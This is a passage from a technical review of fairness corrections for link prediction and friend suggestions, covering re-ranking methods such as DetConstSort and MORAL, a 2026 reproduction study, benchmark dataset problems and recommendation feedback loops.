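A low representation bias also doesn't guarantee that the groups' embeddings have the same distribution. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and a pair's score is the product of its two numbers. Half of group A has 2 and half has −2, while half of group B has 1 and half has −1. A logistic regression can't separate the groups, because both are centred on zero, and the average score is close to zero for every group pair. But the highest scores are all 4 and all belong to A–A pairs, so a top-100 list would contain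 no one from group B.

The score can even reflect a failure of the test. For a dot-product model trained with the parity penalty, Buyl and De Bie report a representation bias of exactly 0.500 in every run on the political blogs and Facebook graphs. They explain that tuning had selected extremely strong regularisation for the classifier, which limits how much it can learn from the embeddings.

### The argument from expressive power

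In 2025, Mattos and colleagues raised a different objection, that fair embeddings need not produce fair links, because standard graph neural networks can't distinguish certain people. These networks can distinguish two nodes only if the Weisfeiler–Lehman test can. The test starts by giving nodes with the same features the same label. It then repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and the labels of its neighbours. If two nodes always receive the same label, the networks give them identical embeddings.

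Mattos and colleagues give an example with three people, v₁, v₂ and v₃. v₂ and v₃ belong to different groups but occupy symmetric positions relative to v₁. A graph neural network gives v₂ and v₃ nearly identical embeddings, so it scores their possible links with v₁ almost equally, even though one link would be same-group and the other cross-group. They conclude that such a network can't detect that one kind of link is underrepresented, or correct for it.

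The point is valid for such pairs, but it applies to few cases. Mattos and colleagues support it only with this illustration and give no proof about fairness or dedicated experiment. Exact symmetry is uncommon among well-connected people, and different profile features would usually break it. It is most likely between people with very few links, such as two new users who have both added only the same friend. The argument also doesn't apply to node2vec, matrix factorisation or DeBayes, because they learn a separate embedding for each person.

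Demographic parity requires equal scores for the two pairs. Equal scores are a problem only if fairness requires the predictor to treat the pairs differently, as it does under the distribution-preserving standard that Mattos and colleagues favour. Embeddings with no group information would fail that standard however expressive the network was, because they would tend to produce a list with the mix of groups found among all possible pairs rather than among the graph's links.

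Experiments by Mattos and colleagues support the same conclusion. They used the same kind of graph neural network in every method, and their own method, MORAL, had the lowest NDKL on all six graphs. MORAL can match the target mix because it uses each pair's groups directly when it builds the list.

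## Can the ranked list be corrected after prediction?

Re-ranking can bring the mix of group pairs in a list of suggestions very close to a chosen target. Accuracy drops little if the predictor has found enough good candidates for every kind of pair. Re-ranking changes only the order in which links appear, whereas the k-hop correction described earlier adjusts their scores. Someone still has to choose the target, and the platform has to know each person's group.

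### Re-ranking in LinkedIn's talent search

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, described how LinkedIn re-ranks candidates in recruiters' searches. They chose to correct the ranking after prediction because the same correction then works with any model. Recruiter searches also filter the model's results, for example to remove people who already work at the recruiter's company, so the last step is the best place to control the final mix of candidates.

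Their rule is that, for every k, each group must hold at least its target share of the first k places, rounded down. The rule works for links as well as people. If the target is 50% A–A, 30% A–B and 20% B–B, the list needs an A–A pair by place 2, a second A–A pair and an A–B pair by place 4, and a B–B pair by place 5.

DetConstSort, short for deterministic constrained sorting, treats these places as deadlines:

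1. Increase k until at least one group needs another item.
2. Add that group's highest-scoring unused item to the end of the list, with k as its deadline. If several groups need an item, start with the one whose next item scores highest.
3. Move the new item up past lower-scoring ones, provided that none of them misses its own deadline.
4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

Suppose the best A–A pairs score 0.90 and 0.80, the best A–B pair scores 0.85, and the best B–B pair scores 0.95. The B–B pair enters the list fourth but moves up to first, because each of the other three can drop one place without falling below its lowest allowed position. The final order is B–B, A–A, A–B, A–A.

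Geyik and colleagues proved that DetConstSort always meets the minimums if each group has enough candidates. LinkedIn deployed a simpler algorithm, DetGreedy, although some later papers, including *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), name DetConstSort as the deployed one. DetGreedy picks the highest-scoring candidate at each place unless a group is about to fall below its minimum or has already reached its maximum. It is certain to meet the minimums only with three groups or fewer, which covers the three group pairs that two genders produce but not the 15 that five continents produce.

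LinkedIn tested DetGreedy on hundreds of thousands of recruiters for three weeks in 2018. The target for each search was the gender mix of everyone who met the recruiter's criteria. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The less favoured gender typically had about 23% fewer of the top 100 places than its target before the change, and about 1% fewer afterwards. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly.

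### What LinkedIn has published about connection suggestions

A recruiter's search has explicit criteria, which give a natural target. Friend suggestions don't, and LinkedIn's published work on them takes a different approach.

Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, re-ranked connection suggestions for real members, but the groups were frequent and infrequent users of the site, not genders. One version, which aimed at equal opportunity, replaced each candidate's score with a percentile among people in the same group who had received invitations. An infrequent member who outscored 70% of invited infrequent members then ranked level with a frequent member who outscored 70% of invited frequent members. The method also accounted for the extra invitations that people near the top of a list get because more users see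 them.

After connection suggestions were re-ranked, infrequent members received 5.7% more invitations and accepted 4.9% more, with no significant change for frequent members. Re-ranking can therefore help one group without obviously harming the other, at least when the groups differ in activity.

Three years later, *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) set out the company's general policy. For people who appear in connection suggestions, the default standard is predictive parity, which means that candidates with the same score should be equally likely to receive an invitation, whatever their group. LinkedIn treats re-ranking towards a target mix as a separate decision about the product.

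Predictive parity doesn't prevent one-sided lists. The crude predictor from the 100-person example satisfies it exactly, because 10% of the pairs that score 0.10 are linked and 5% of the pairs that score 0.05 are linked, whatever groups they connect. Yet its top 100 pairs are all A–A. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that their standard can preserve the status quo. They suggest using a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to recommend people the model has too little data about.

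The gender experiment concerned People Also Viewed, a feature that suggests profiles related to the one a member is viewing. Women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating them. Adjusting scores separately for women and men reduced the gap from 13.3% to zero in tests on past data. The best method that ignored gender reduced it only to 10.7%.

In a live test, the adjustment increased actions such as clicks on suggested profiles by 2%. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and reported slightly fewer as unwanted. The researchers caution that the two halves of the test could influence each other. The result shows that correcting scores by gender can improve suggestions, though in this case the model had a measurable error to correct. Reaching a target mix may require reordering the list even when the scores are right.

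### MORAL: separate predictors, then a merge

MORAL, the method of Mattos and colleagues, trains one predictor for each group pair, using only links of that kind. With two groups, this produces separate ranked lists for A–A, A–B and B–B. MORAL then merges them one place at a time. At each place, it takes the top remaining node pair from whichever list would bring the mix of group pairs so far closest to the target, as measured by KL-divergence.

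The table shows the first five places for a target of 50% A–A, 30% A–B and 20% B–B. The middle columns give the divergence after each possible choice.

| Place | If A–A | If A–B | If B–B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 1.204 | 1.609 | A–A |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.255 | 0.458 | A–B |
| 3 | 0.227 | 0.397 | 0.070 | B–B |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.138 | 0.239 | A–A |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.107 | A–B |

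After five places the mix is 40% A–A, 40% A–B and 20% B–B. After ten it matches the target exactly.

MORAL uses the scores only to choose among pairs of the same kind, such as which A–A pair fills an A–A place. It would put an A–A pair first even if the best B–B pair were far more likely to be a real link, whereas DetConstSort could put the B–B pair first. As long as no list runs out, MORAL's NDKL therefore depends only on the target and the length of the list. Because a low NDKL is close to guaranteed, the informative result of any test is how much the merge reduces precision.

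Mattos and colleagues tested MORAL on six graphs, with each graph's existing mix of links as the target. MORAL's precision at 1,000 ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. DetConstSort did far worse in the same tests, with a precision of 0.00 on two graphs. A method that only reorders a reasonable predictor's output should not do worse than guessing, so a coding mistake was a likely explanation.

### The 2026 reproduction

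Oldenburg and colleagues repeated the experiments. They found several errors in the released code:

- It calculated the target from the groups of individual people, not from the mix of links.
- Its merge compared raw counts with the target's shares, which distorted the divergence.
- It calculated the demographic parity gap from the group of one person in each pair, not from whether the two people shared a group.

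The code also did not include NDKL or a procedure for splitting the data. The original researchers sent their NDKL code on request, but it differed slightly from the published formula, so Oldenburg and colleagues wrote their own. They then ran MORAL and DetConstSort on the same three predictors, so only the merging differed. Each cell below gives NDKL over the top 1,000 pairs, followed by precision.

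| Graph | MORAL, original | DetConstSort, original | MORAL, repeated | DetConstSort, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.04 / 0.95 | 0.15 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.02 / 0.97 |
| Credit-card clients | 0.01 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 |
| German bank clients | 0.03 / 0.96 | 0.04 / 0.55 | 0.01 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.95 |
| Basketball players | 0.02 / 0.80 | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.75 | 0.01 / 0.75 |
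| Pokec, first sample | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 |
| Pokec, second sample | 0.04 / 0.98 | 0.23 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 |

The sensitive attribute is gender for Facebook and the German bank, age for the credit-card clients, and nationality for the basketball players. For Pokec, the original paper and its code differ on whether the attribute is gender or region, and the repeat study used gender.

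The reproduction confirmed that MORAL produces balanced lists with high precision, and that NDKL detects imbalances that the two-way demographic parity gap misses. But MORAL's large lead over DetConstSort disappeared. The two methods had the same precision to two decimal places on every graph, and their NDKL differed by at most 0.02. Other methods improved too. FairAdj's precision on Facebook rose from 0.42 to 0.94. On the German bank graph, FairAdj matched MORAL's NDKL of 0.01 and had higher precision (0.99).

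AWRF, the other rank-based measure, separated the two re-ranking methods more clearly. On the Pokec graphs it was about 0.12 for DetConstSort and 0.002 or less for MORAL. However, a list that met DetConstSort's minimums at every position would have an AWRF of at most about 0.03 for the same target. The tested version therefore probably used a different target mix or failed to meet its own minimums, so even the repaired comparison may be unfair to DetConstSort.

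### How much did re-ranking itself achieve?

Oldenburg and colleagues also compared MORAL's lists with lists that simply sorted the same three predictors' output by score. They added two graphs to the original six, one of airports linked by flights and one of linked Wikipedia pages. On average, the merge cut NDKL by 66.9%, from 0.0197 to 0.0065, and AWRF by 92.6%. The two-way parity gap fell on most of the graphs but rose from 0.001 to 0.017 on the graph of basketball players.

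These percentages are less impressive than they sound because there was little imbalance to remove. The researchers sampled non-links with the same mix of group pairs as the real links, so the candidate pool already matched the target. For most of these graphs, 1,000 pairs drawn at random from such a pool would have an NDKL of about 0.02, roughly the average before re-ranking. After re-ranking, the lists were about as balanced as possible. On Facebook, most of MORAL's remaining NDKL of 0.008 comes from the first position, where a mismatch is unavoidable.

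A real platform's pool of unlinked pairs would not match the target so closely. The merge could still produce the right mix, but it might lose more precision. In the 100-person example, giving the crude predictor's top 100 the graph's existing mix would cut the expected number of real links from 10 to the 7.6 calculated earlier, because the A–B and B–B pairs that move up are only half as likely to be links as the pairs they replace.

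The tests largely avoided this problem. The first Pokec sample, for example, had at least 36,000 hidden links for 1,000 places, so each predictor could fill its share with near-certain links. The basketball graph is much smaller, and precision there was only 0.75.

### Does homophily make re-ranking harder?

Oldenburg and colleagues generated artificial graphs of 1,000 people to test this. They varied the minority's share of the population from 5% to 50% and separately set each group's tendency to link to its own members. They gave people random features, which provided the predictors with no information about groups.

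MORAL's NDKL stayed low throughout but was highest when about 60% of links were same-group. This peak probably comes from how NDKL is calculated, so it doesn't show that predictors are most biased at that level of homophily. The first place in a list matches the target worst when the three group pairs have equal shares. Two of the three pairs are same-group, so equal shares mean that 67% of links are same-group.

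Precision tended to fall as same-group links became more common, because the predictor for cross-group links had fewer examples to learn from. Separate predictors may therefore work less well for country, which divides friendships sharply, than for gender.

### Continents, regions and the number of predictors

With m groups, MORAL needs m(m + 1)/2 predictors, one for each group pair. For the 34 regions in the Sina Weibo study, it would need 595, and many of them would have hardly any links to learn from. The continent graph used to test DeBayes has only 6,965 links for its 15 group pairs, before a researcher sets some aside for testing.

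The age-band test by Oldenburg and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used up to ten bands of credit-card clients, which make 55 group pairs. Precision stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, although AWRF rose along with NDKL. This is encouraging for continents, but the links were unusually easy to predict because the researchers had created them by joining each client to the ten with the most similar records. Friendships don't follow personal features so closely.

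Mattos and colleagues also tested a version of MORAL with fewer predictors on a citation graph with seven topics, training one per topic instead of one per pair of topics. Its NDKL was 0.047, against 0.048 for the next best method, so most of MORAL's advantage was gone.

Not all re-ranking has this problem. DetConstSort can reorder the output of a single predictor, and MORAL's merge could do the same after sorting that output by group pair. Oldenburg and colleagues leave open whether separate predictors are needed.

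### Who sets the target, and who knows the groups?

Choosing a target mix is a value judgement, whichever algorithm enforces it. Geyik and colleagues say the target could come from a reference population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment. Re-ranking at least makes the choice explicit and easy to change. In the 100-person example, switching the target from the mix of existing links to the mix of possible pairs would reduce the expected number of real links in the crude predictor's top 100 from 7.6 to 6.8.

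Re-ranking also requires the platform to know people's groups every time it builds a list, whereas some of the earlier corrections require this only during training. By 2022, more than 10 million members had shared some aspect of their identity through LinkedIn's Self-ID programme, but LinkedIn had over 630 million members as early as 2019. A platform could treat "undisclosed" as a third gender value, which would increase the number of group pairs from three to six. But the undisclosed group could receive a fair share of places and still contain very few women.

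Inferring the missing labels introduces errors. If each label is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, 19% of pairs have at least one wrong label. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested DetConstSort with realistic error rates. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* cites their work as evidence that the algorithm is sensitive to such errors. In the latter paper's image-search test, inaccurate labels made DetConstSort's results unfair even before any images were perturbed. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept deliberately blurred labels for measuring group differences but not for correcting them, because that would mean knowingly giving individual members the wrong score.

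The MORAL experiments also ranked pairs from the whole graph together, whereas a friend-suggestion system gives each person a separate list. A group A member's list cannot contain a B–B pair, so the platform would need a target for each person. If that target were the average mix of friends among group A's members, seven or eight of a member's ten suggestions would come from A, compared with all ten under the crude predictor. LinkedIn's recruiter test shows that re-ranking can work on many separate lists, but neither Mattos and colleagues nor Oldenburg and colleagues tried it for individual users.

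## Which methods hold up when tested on the same graphs?

None of the corrections described so far works well on every kind of graph. Researchers have also tested most of them on the same few public graphs, some of which don't contain social ties.

### Thousands of artificial graphs

Real social graphs with known attributes are scarce, and nobody can change a real graph's homophily while leaving everything else alone. For *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey and colleagues therefore generated thousands of artificial graphs. Their generator adds people one at a time. Each newcomer picks existing members to link to, and a member's chance is proportional to

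(member's number of links) + (e^β − 1, if the member is in the newcomer's group)

With β = 0, newcomers favour well-connected people and ignore groups. With β = 2, members of the newcomer's own group get a bonus worth 6.4 extra links. A newcomer choosing between two people with five links each is 2.3 times as likely to pick the one in their own group. If both people have 100 links, the advantage is only 6%. A second setting, α, controls the relative sizes of the two groups.

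The researchers tuned the remaining settings to imitate three real graphs:

| Setting | Real graph and attribute | How newcomers find links | Assortativity, real / artificial | Links per person, real / artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 1,222 American political blogs, leaning | Anywhere in the graph, in very uneven numbers | 0.81 / 0.82 | 27.4 / 28.6 |
| Friendship | 1,034 Facebook users, gender | Mostly among the friends of a first contact | 0.06 / 0.06 | 52 / 33 |
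| Collaboration | 860 researchers in a French archive, gender guessed from names | Only through a first contact and that person's co-authors | 0.10 / 0.08 | 6.1 / 6.5 |

The imitation is weakest for friendship, where the artificial people have about a third fewer links than the real ones.

Combining 32 values of α with 32 of β gave 1,024 graphs per setting. On each graph, node2vec, matrix factorisation and a graph neural network recommended ten new links to every person, and the researchers measured demographic parity and equal opportunity.

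### Assortativity explains most of the gaps

Marey and colleagues also described each graph with 14 measures of the groups' positions, including assortativity. Others compare how many links the groups have, how far apart they are, or how mixed their members' friends are. This last measure, heterogeneity, is 1 for someone with equal numbers of friends in both groups and 0 for someone whose friends are all in one group. In the 100-person example, average heterogeneity is 0.51 for group A and 0.79 for group B.

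A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicted the fairness results from these measures. The measures explained at least 99% of the variation in demographic parity and 91% to 97% of the variation in equal opportunity. Assortativity alone accounted for 81% to 97% of the explained variation. Its share was lowest for demographic parity in the friendship setting, where heterogeneity mattered more.

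These figures probably overstate how predictable real graphs would be. Only α and β varied within each setting, so any measures that reveal those two numbers would predict the gaps well. Marey and colleagues also don't report testing the random forest on graphs it had not seen in training. Their graphs cover a much wider range of assortativity than is usual for gender. An assortativity difference as large as 0.1 versus 0.8 will dominate a comparison of graphs, but assortativity may explain much less of the difference between two real graphs with values of 0.06 and 0.10.

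### Six corrections, three settings

Marey and colleagues tested DeBayes, CrossWalk, FairAdj, FLIP, UGE and MORAL on 256 graphs per setting, a number they chose because corrective methods take longer to train. Fairness varied much more from graph to graph than accuracy did. A platform could therefore pick a method with good average results, see normal accuracy on its own graph, and still get a large fairness gap.

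In the opinion setting, DeBayes, FLIP and MORAL had higher accuracy and smaller demographic parity gaps. These graphs have very well-connected hubs on each side and few links between the sides. Random walks get stuck around one side's hubs, so methods that rely on them tend to miss cross-group links. MORAL trains a separate predictor for those links, FLIP penalises embeddings that reveal whether two people share a group, and DeBayes accounts for the hubs' popularity in its prior.

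In the friendship setting, no single feature separates the groups so sharply. FLIP and CrossWalk were the fairest, but FLIP reduced AUC and CrossWalk reduced accuracy in the top ten suggestions.

In the collaboration setting, the main problem is the long distances between the groups. Only DeBayes clearly improved both demographic parity and equal opportunity. FairAdj and MORAL lost accuracy with little benefit. MORAL splits the links among three predictors, which leaves each with little training data when people average only six or seven links.

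Marey and colleagues conclude that a correction works when it addresses the graph's actual source of bias. The results fit this, but they didn't test their explanations by switching off parts of the methods. Their account of DeBayes is also doubtful. They say it succeeds in the collaboration setting because it reverses the effect of degree at prediction time, but the prediction prior Buyl and De Bie designed keeps everyone's degree and drops only the group pattern. The comparison may also be unfair to MORAL, which aims for the graph's existing mix of links rather than demographic parity.

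### With homophily held constant

Marey and colleagues tested whether anything besides homophily matters for fairness. They ranked the graphs by each measure and by each method's fairness, removed the part of each ranking that assortativity could predict, and correlated what was left. In all three settings, demographic parity was still worse in graphs where hubs, mixed friendships or the flow of information differed more between the groups. For equal opportunity, the direction of the relationship changed with the method and the setting. No method was robust to all of these differences.

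So assortativity alone isn't enough to predict how well a correction will work. But after accounting for assortativity, these graphs differ mainly in the relative size of their groups, so much of the remaining effect could come from group size rather than from three separate features. The generator handles only two groups, so the study provides no evidence about continents.

### Graphs without friendships

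The German and Credit graphs, which appear in many fairness tests, began as tables of bank clients and credit-card clients. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) linked clients with similar records, using a cutoff of 80% of the maximum similarity for German and 70% for Credit. Linked clients therefore have similar records but may never have met.

In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) checked whether such links contain useful information by predicting a label for each person, such as whether a client would default, with and without the links. The gap in the table is the difference in the rate of positive predictions between groups.

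| Graph | Accuracy without links | Accuracy with links | Gap without links | Gap with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.3 points | 36.7 points |
| Credit | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.3 points | 11.5 points |
| Pokec-z (real friendships) | 65.2% | 69.4% | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |

On German and Credit, the links made the predictions much less fair without making them more accurate, while Pokec's friendships improved accuracy. This experiment predicted labels instead of links, but it suggests that similarity links add little information beyond the records they were built from. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) also warns that similarity graphs may not represent the segregation in real social networks.

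Two studies may use different data under the same graph name. For Credit, Qian and colleagues list 1,421,858 links among 30,000 clients, while Mattos and colleagues list 96,165 among the same number. Counting each link in both directions would only double the total, so it can't explain this roughly 15-fold difference.

The rule for choosing the final version of a model can also change the gap. Qian and colleagues trained one method on the German dataset and applied two common rules. Accuracy was 69.2% with both, but the gap was 2.6 points with one and 8.2 with the other. They found that *Towards a Unified Framework* had used different rules for its own method and a competitor's.

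The continent graph from the DeBayes tests contains social ties but is very small. If a test hides 20% of the graph's links, each group pair has 93 hidden links on average, and the rarest pairs must have far fewer. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) adds two new co-authorship graphs, which could make such tests more reliable.

The evidence on gender is also narrow. Marey and colleagues' friendship setting uses a Facebook ego network, meaning one user's friends and the links among them. The Facebook graphs in the FLIP and MORAL tests are almost the same size and probably come from the same user. If so, several of the gender results depend on one person's friends.

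### Gender or region on Pokec?

Much of the evidence from larger friendship graphs comes from Pokec-n and Pokec-z, two samples of Pokec users that Dai and Wang (2020) created for *Say No to the Discrimination*. Each sample contains users from two major regions, and the paper used region as the sensitive attribute. The profiles also include gender, and later papers have confused the two attributes.

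Mattos and colleagues call the attribute gender and report that 5% of links are cross-group in both samples. Comparing this figure with the share of cross-group links for each attribute shows which one it describes:

| Sample | Reported as "gender" | Cross-region links | Cross-gender links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | 5% | 4.3% | 54.4% |
| Pokec-z | 5% | 4.5% | 54.9% |

The regional figures come from Dai and Wang's counts, and the gender figures from Oldenburg and colleagues' measurements of homophily. The 5% fits the share of links between regions and can't be the share between genders. A table of dataset statistics in the reproduction partly repeats the mistake, giving 54% cross-gender links for Pokec-n but still 5% for Pokec-z.

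In both samples, assortativity is about 0.9 for region and −0.1 for gender. The vast majority of friendships are within a region, but friendships between genders are slightly more common than expected by chance. If a study labels region as gender, its claim to have reduced gender segregation is really about region. Applying the 5% target to gender could also do harm, because a platform would then include only 50 cross-gender pairs in a list of 1,000, although about 540 of every 1,000 existing friendships are cross-gender.

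If the original MORAL experiments used region, some of the apparent improvement on Pokec in the reproduction, including DetConstSort's lower NDKL, may come from switching to gender, which has a different mix of links.

The result of a fairness test can reverse when the sensitive attribute changes. In *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025), uncorrected predictions about Pokec-z users failed the test at several settings when the attribute was gender, but mostly passed when it was region. Recent papers differ on which attribute to use. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (2024) uses region, while *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) gives gender as its example. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) avoided the problem by drawing a new sample of 69,949 users for gender, without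 selecting them by region. Researchers could catch most errors involving the attribute by comparing the share of cross-group links with earlier reports.

### What each kind of correction requires

A platform has to retrain its predictor to use a method that changes the graph or the embeddings. DetConstSort doesn't require retraining, but it needs people's group labels every time the platform builds a list. MORAL needs the labels both in training and when building lists.

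Several methods run out of memory on larger graphs. In Mattos and colleagues' tests, this happened to FairEGM and EDITS on both Pokec samples, and to FairAdj and FairLP on both Pokec samples and Credit. FairAdj failed on the same three graphs when Oldenburg and colleagues used a different graphics processor. Each Pokec sample has fewer than 70,000 users, so the tested versions of these methods are far from ready for a large platform. Fairwalk, UGE, DetConstSort and MORAL ran on all six graphs, but MORAL's predictors took almost three hours to train on Pokec-z, compared with three minutes on Facebook.

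Fairwalk finished the test on the graph of basketball players, but its precision in the reproduction was 0.53, compared with 0.75 for both re-ranking methods. Some of that difference may come from the predictors, because Fairwalk used random-walk embeddings and the re-ranking methods used graph neural networks.

A platform may also want to change a correction later, which is easy with re-ranking. Buyl and De Bie point out that DeBayes can switch its correction on or off at prediction time by using a different prior. FairAdj and FLIP must be retrained to change the balance between fairness and accuracy.

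### When people don't disclose the attribute

Most of these tests assume that the researcher knows everyone's group. That information is unusually easy to get for Pokec because its profiles were public by default, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). By contrast, Dai and Wang cite a finding that only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public. Missing values are an even bigger problem for links than for people, because classifying a link requires the group of both users. If 14% of users disclosed their group independently of one another, only about 2% of pairs would have a disclosed group at both ends.

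Dai and Wang's method, FairGNN, trains one graph neural network to estimate the missing attributes, then another to make predictions that don't reveal those estimates. They gave it the regions of only 200 users in each Pokec sample. But region is easy to estimate there, because about 95% of friendships are within one region. Gender would probably be harder to estimate from so few users.

People who disclose an attribute may also differ from those who don't. In *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues give the example of software engineering, where men may be more willing than women to state their gender. A model trained on the disclosed profiles would then learn mostly about men. Their method, FGLISA, tries to isolate the information that the attribute influences and uses only that to fill in the missing attributes.

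FGLISA also fixes its inferred gender labels before fairness training begins, so training can't reduce the measured gap by relabeling people. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women receive a positive prediction, a gap of 20 points. A model that could revise its inferred labels during training could relabel ten of the men with positive predictions as women. The rates would become 50 out of 90 and 50 out of 110, which would roughly halve the gap without changing any of the predictions.

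On Pokec-z, FGLISA had a gap of 2.7 points, compared with 5.8 for FairGNN and 7.5 for an uncorrected network, and the three had similar accuracy. On Pokec-n, FGLISA's gap was 1.6 points, compared with 3.6 for FairGNN, but FairGNN was 5 points more accurate. FGLISA's lead over the next fairest method was smaller than the variation between runs. FairGNN and FGLISA were built to predict labels for people, so these results don't measure how well either would correct friend suggestions.

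Filling in missing sensitive attributes means inferring what people chose not to disclose. An accurate inference gives the platform a record of what they withheld, while an inaccurate one causes the correction to treat many of them as members of the wrong group. Some methods, including the one in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes*, use no data on sensitive attributes. But Wang and colleagues warn that some of these approaches can protect groups that don't match the real ones.

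### The methods side by side

| Method | Needs people's groups | Computing needs | Strongest result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwalk | In training | Ran on Pokec | More even recommendation rates by gender and race on Instagram | No effect on people whose friends are all in one group |
| CrossWalk | In training | Extra walks to find group boundaries | Among the fairest in the friendship setting | Less accurate top-ten suggestions |
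| FairDrop | In training | Memory grows with the number of links | Hid continent much better than Fairwalk | Little effect on a standard graph neural network |
| FairAdj | In training | Ran out of memory on Credit and Pokec | Large cut in the two-way gap on a citation graph | Often loses accuracy |
| DyadicOT | In training | Needs a cost for every cross-group pair | Closest to parity on a citation graph | Lost over 20 points of accuracy |
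| FairLink | In training | Largest test had under 20,000 nodes | Small gaps for gender and continent at little cost | Can hide differences between A–A and B–B pairs |
| FLIP | In training | Trains a second network as an adversary | Did well in the opinion and friendship settings | Lost AUC in the friendship setting |
| DeBayes | In training | No slower than the model it builds on | Did well in the opinion and collaboration settings | A flexible classifier could still recover continent |
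| UGE | In training | Ran on Pokec | Hid region better than adversarial training | Region remained partly recoverable |
| Equal opportunity penalty | In training | More than doubled training time on Facebook | Cut the gap by 81% to 93% with little loss of AUC | Attribute as easy to recover as before |
| DetConstSort | When building lists | Works with an existing predictor | Matched MORAL's precision in the reproduction | Needs enough good candidates of every kind |
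| MORAL | In training and when building lists | One predictor per group pair | Mix of links very close to the target | Lost accuracy in the collaboration setting |

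## What happens when recommended links join the graph?

The tests described so far treat the graph as fixed. On a real platform, people accept some suggestions, the accepted links join the graph, and the platform trains its next predictor on them together with the links people formed on their own. In this feedback loop, a group difference in one round's suggestions becomes part of the next round's training data.

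### Three rounds with the 100-person graph

Suppose a platform uses the crude predictor, which scores each pair of people by the current link rate for their combination of groups, and shows each person ten suggestions. Everyone accepts 10% of their suggestions, regardless of group, and no links form or disappear in any other way. Each round adds about 100 links, and the platform recalculates the three link rates before the next round.

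| | A–A links (rate) | A–B links (rate) | B–B links (rate) | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 177 (10%) | 120 (5%) | 39 (5%) | 0.14 |
| After round 1 | 237 (13.4%) | 144 (6.0%) | 55 (7.0%) | 0.20 |
| After round 2 | 297 (16.8%) | 144 (6.0%) | 95 (12.2%) | 0.37 |
| After round 3 | 357 (20.2%) | 144 (6.0%) | 135 (17.3%) | 0.48 |

In the first round, members of A see only other members of A, while members of B see a random mix because all their candidates tie. A B–B pair can appear on both members' lists, but an A–B pair can appear only on the B member's list, so B–B pairs gain links about twice as fast, which breaks the tie. From the second round on, members of B see only other members of B, and no more cross-group links form.

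Nobody in this example prefers their own group when accepting suggestions. If the platform had never recalculated the link rates, assortativity would have reached only 0.26 after three rounds, so nearly half of the final figure comes from retraining. Ten random suggestions per person would have lowered assortativity to 0.07.

The gap in popularity, by contrast, narrows. Members of A start with 1.6 times as many links as members of B and end with 1.4 times as many. A platform that tracked only links per person would conclude that the groups were becoming more equal.

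Real predictors use many more signals, and people also make friends without any prompting, so a real network would change more slowly.

### Women's visibility on Instagram

Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, reports that Ana-Andreea Stoica, then a graduate student at Columbia University, and two colleagues looked for this kind of amplification in real data. They collected likes and comments among 550,000 Instagram users in 2014. Men were 1.2 times as likely to respond to a man's photo as to a woman's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to respond to a woman's photo as to a man's.

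The researchers ran two recommenders on this network, the Adamic/Adar score and a two-step random walk, and counted how often each recommender would suggest each user.

| Accounts | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | 54% |
| Connected to at least 10 users | 48% |
| Suggested at least 10 times by Adamic/Adar | 36% |
| Suggested at least 23 times by Adamic/Adar | 26% |
| Suggested at least 10 times by the random walk | 30% |
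| Suggested at least 12 times by the random walk | 28% |

Martineau words some of these figures as percentages of all women, but they are consistent only if read as women's share of the accounts at each level. The article also lists women as 54% of the top 0.1% of accounts by engagement, which is hard to reconcile with Stoica's own lecture slides, where women's share falls as accounts become more popular.

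Women were the majority in this sample, so an advantage for the larger group can't explain the result. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), a detailed summary of the study, attributes it to unequal homophily. Men favoured men more strongly than women favoured women, which outweighed women's larger numbers.

The data predate Instagram's suggested accounts, and no user saw the researchers' suggestions. The study therefore shows what two simple recommenders would have suggested in a single round, based on likes and comments, rather than what Instagram's own system later did.

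To study growth over time, the researchers used a mathematical model:

1. A newcomer joins, in the red minority with probability r and otherwise in the blue majority.
2. The newcomer picks an existing person, either at random or by copying someone else's link, which favours popular people.
3. If the two have the same colour, a link forms. If not, it forms with probability ρ.
4. In the version with recommendations, some links come instead from existing members, who follow two links at random and then apply the same rule.

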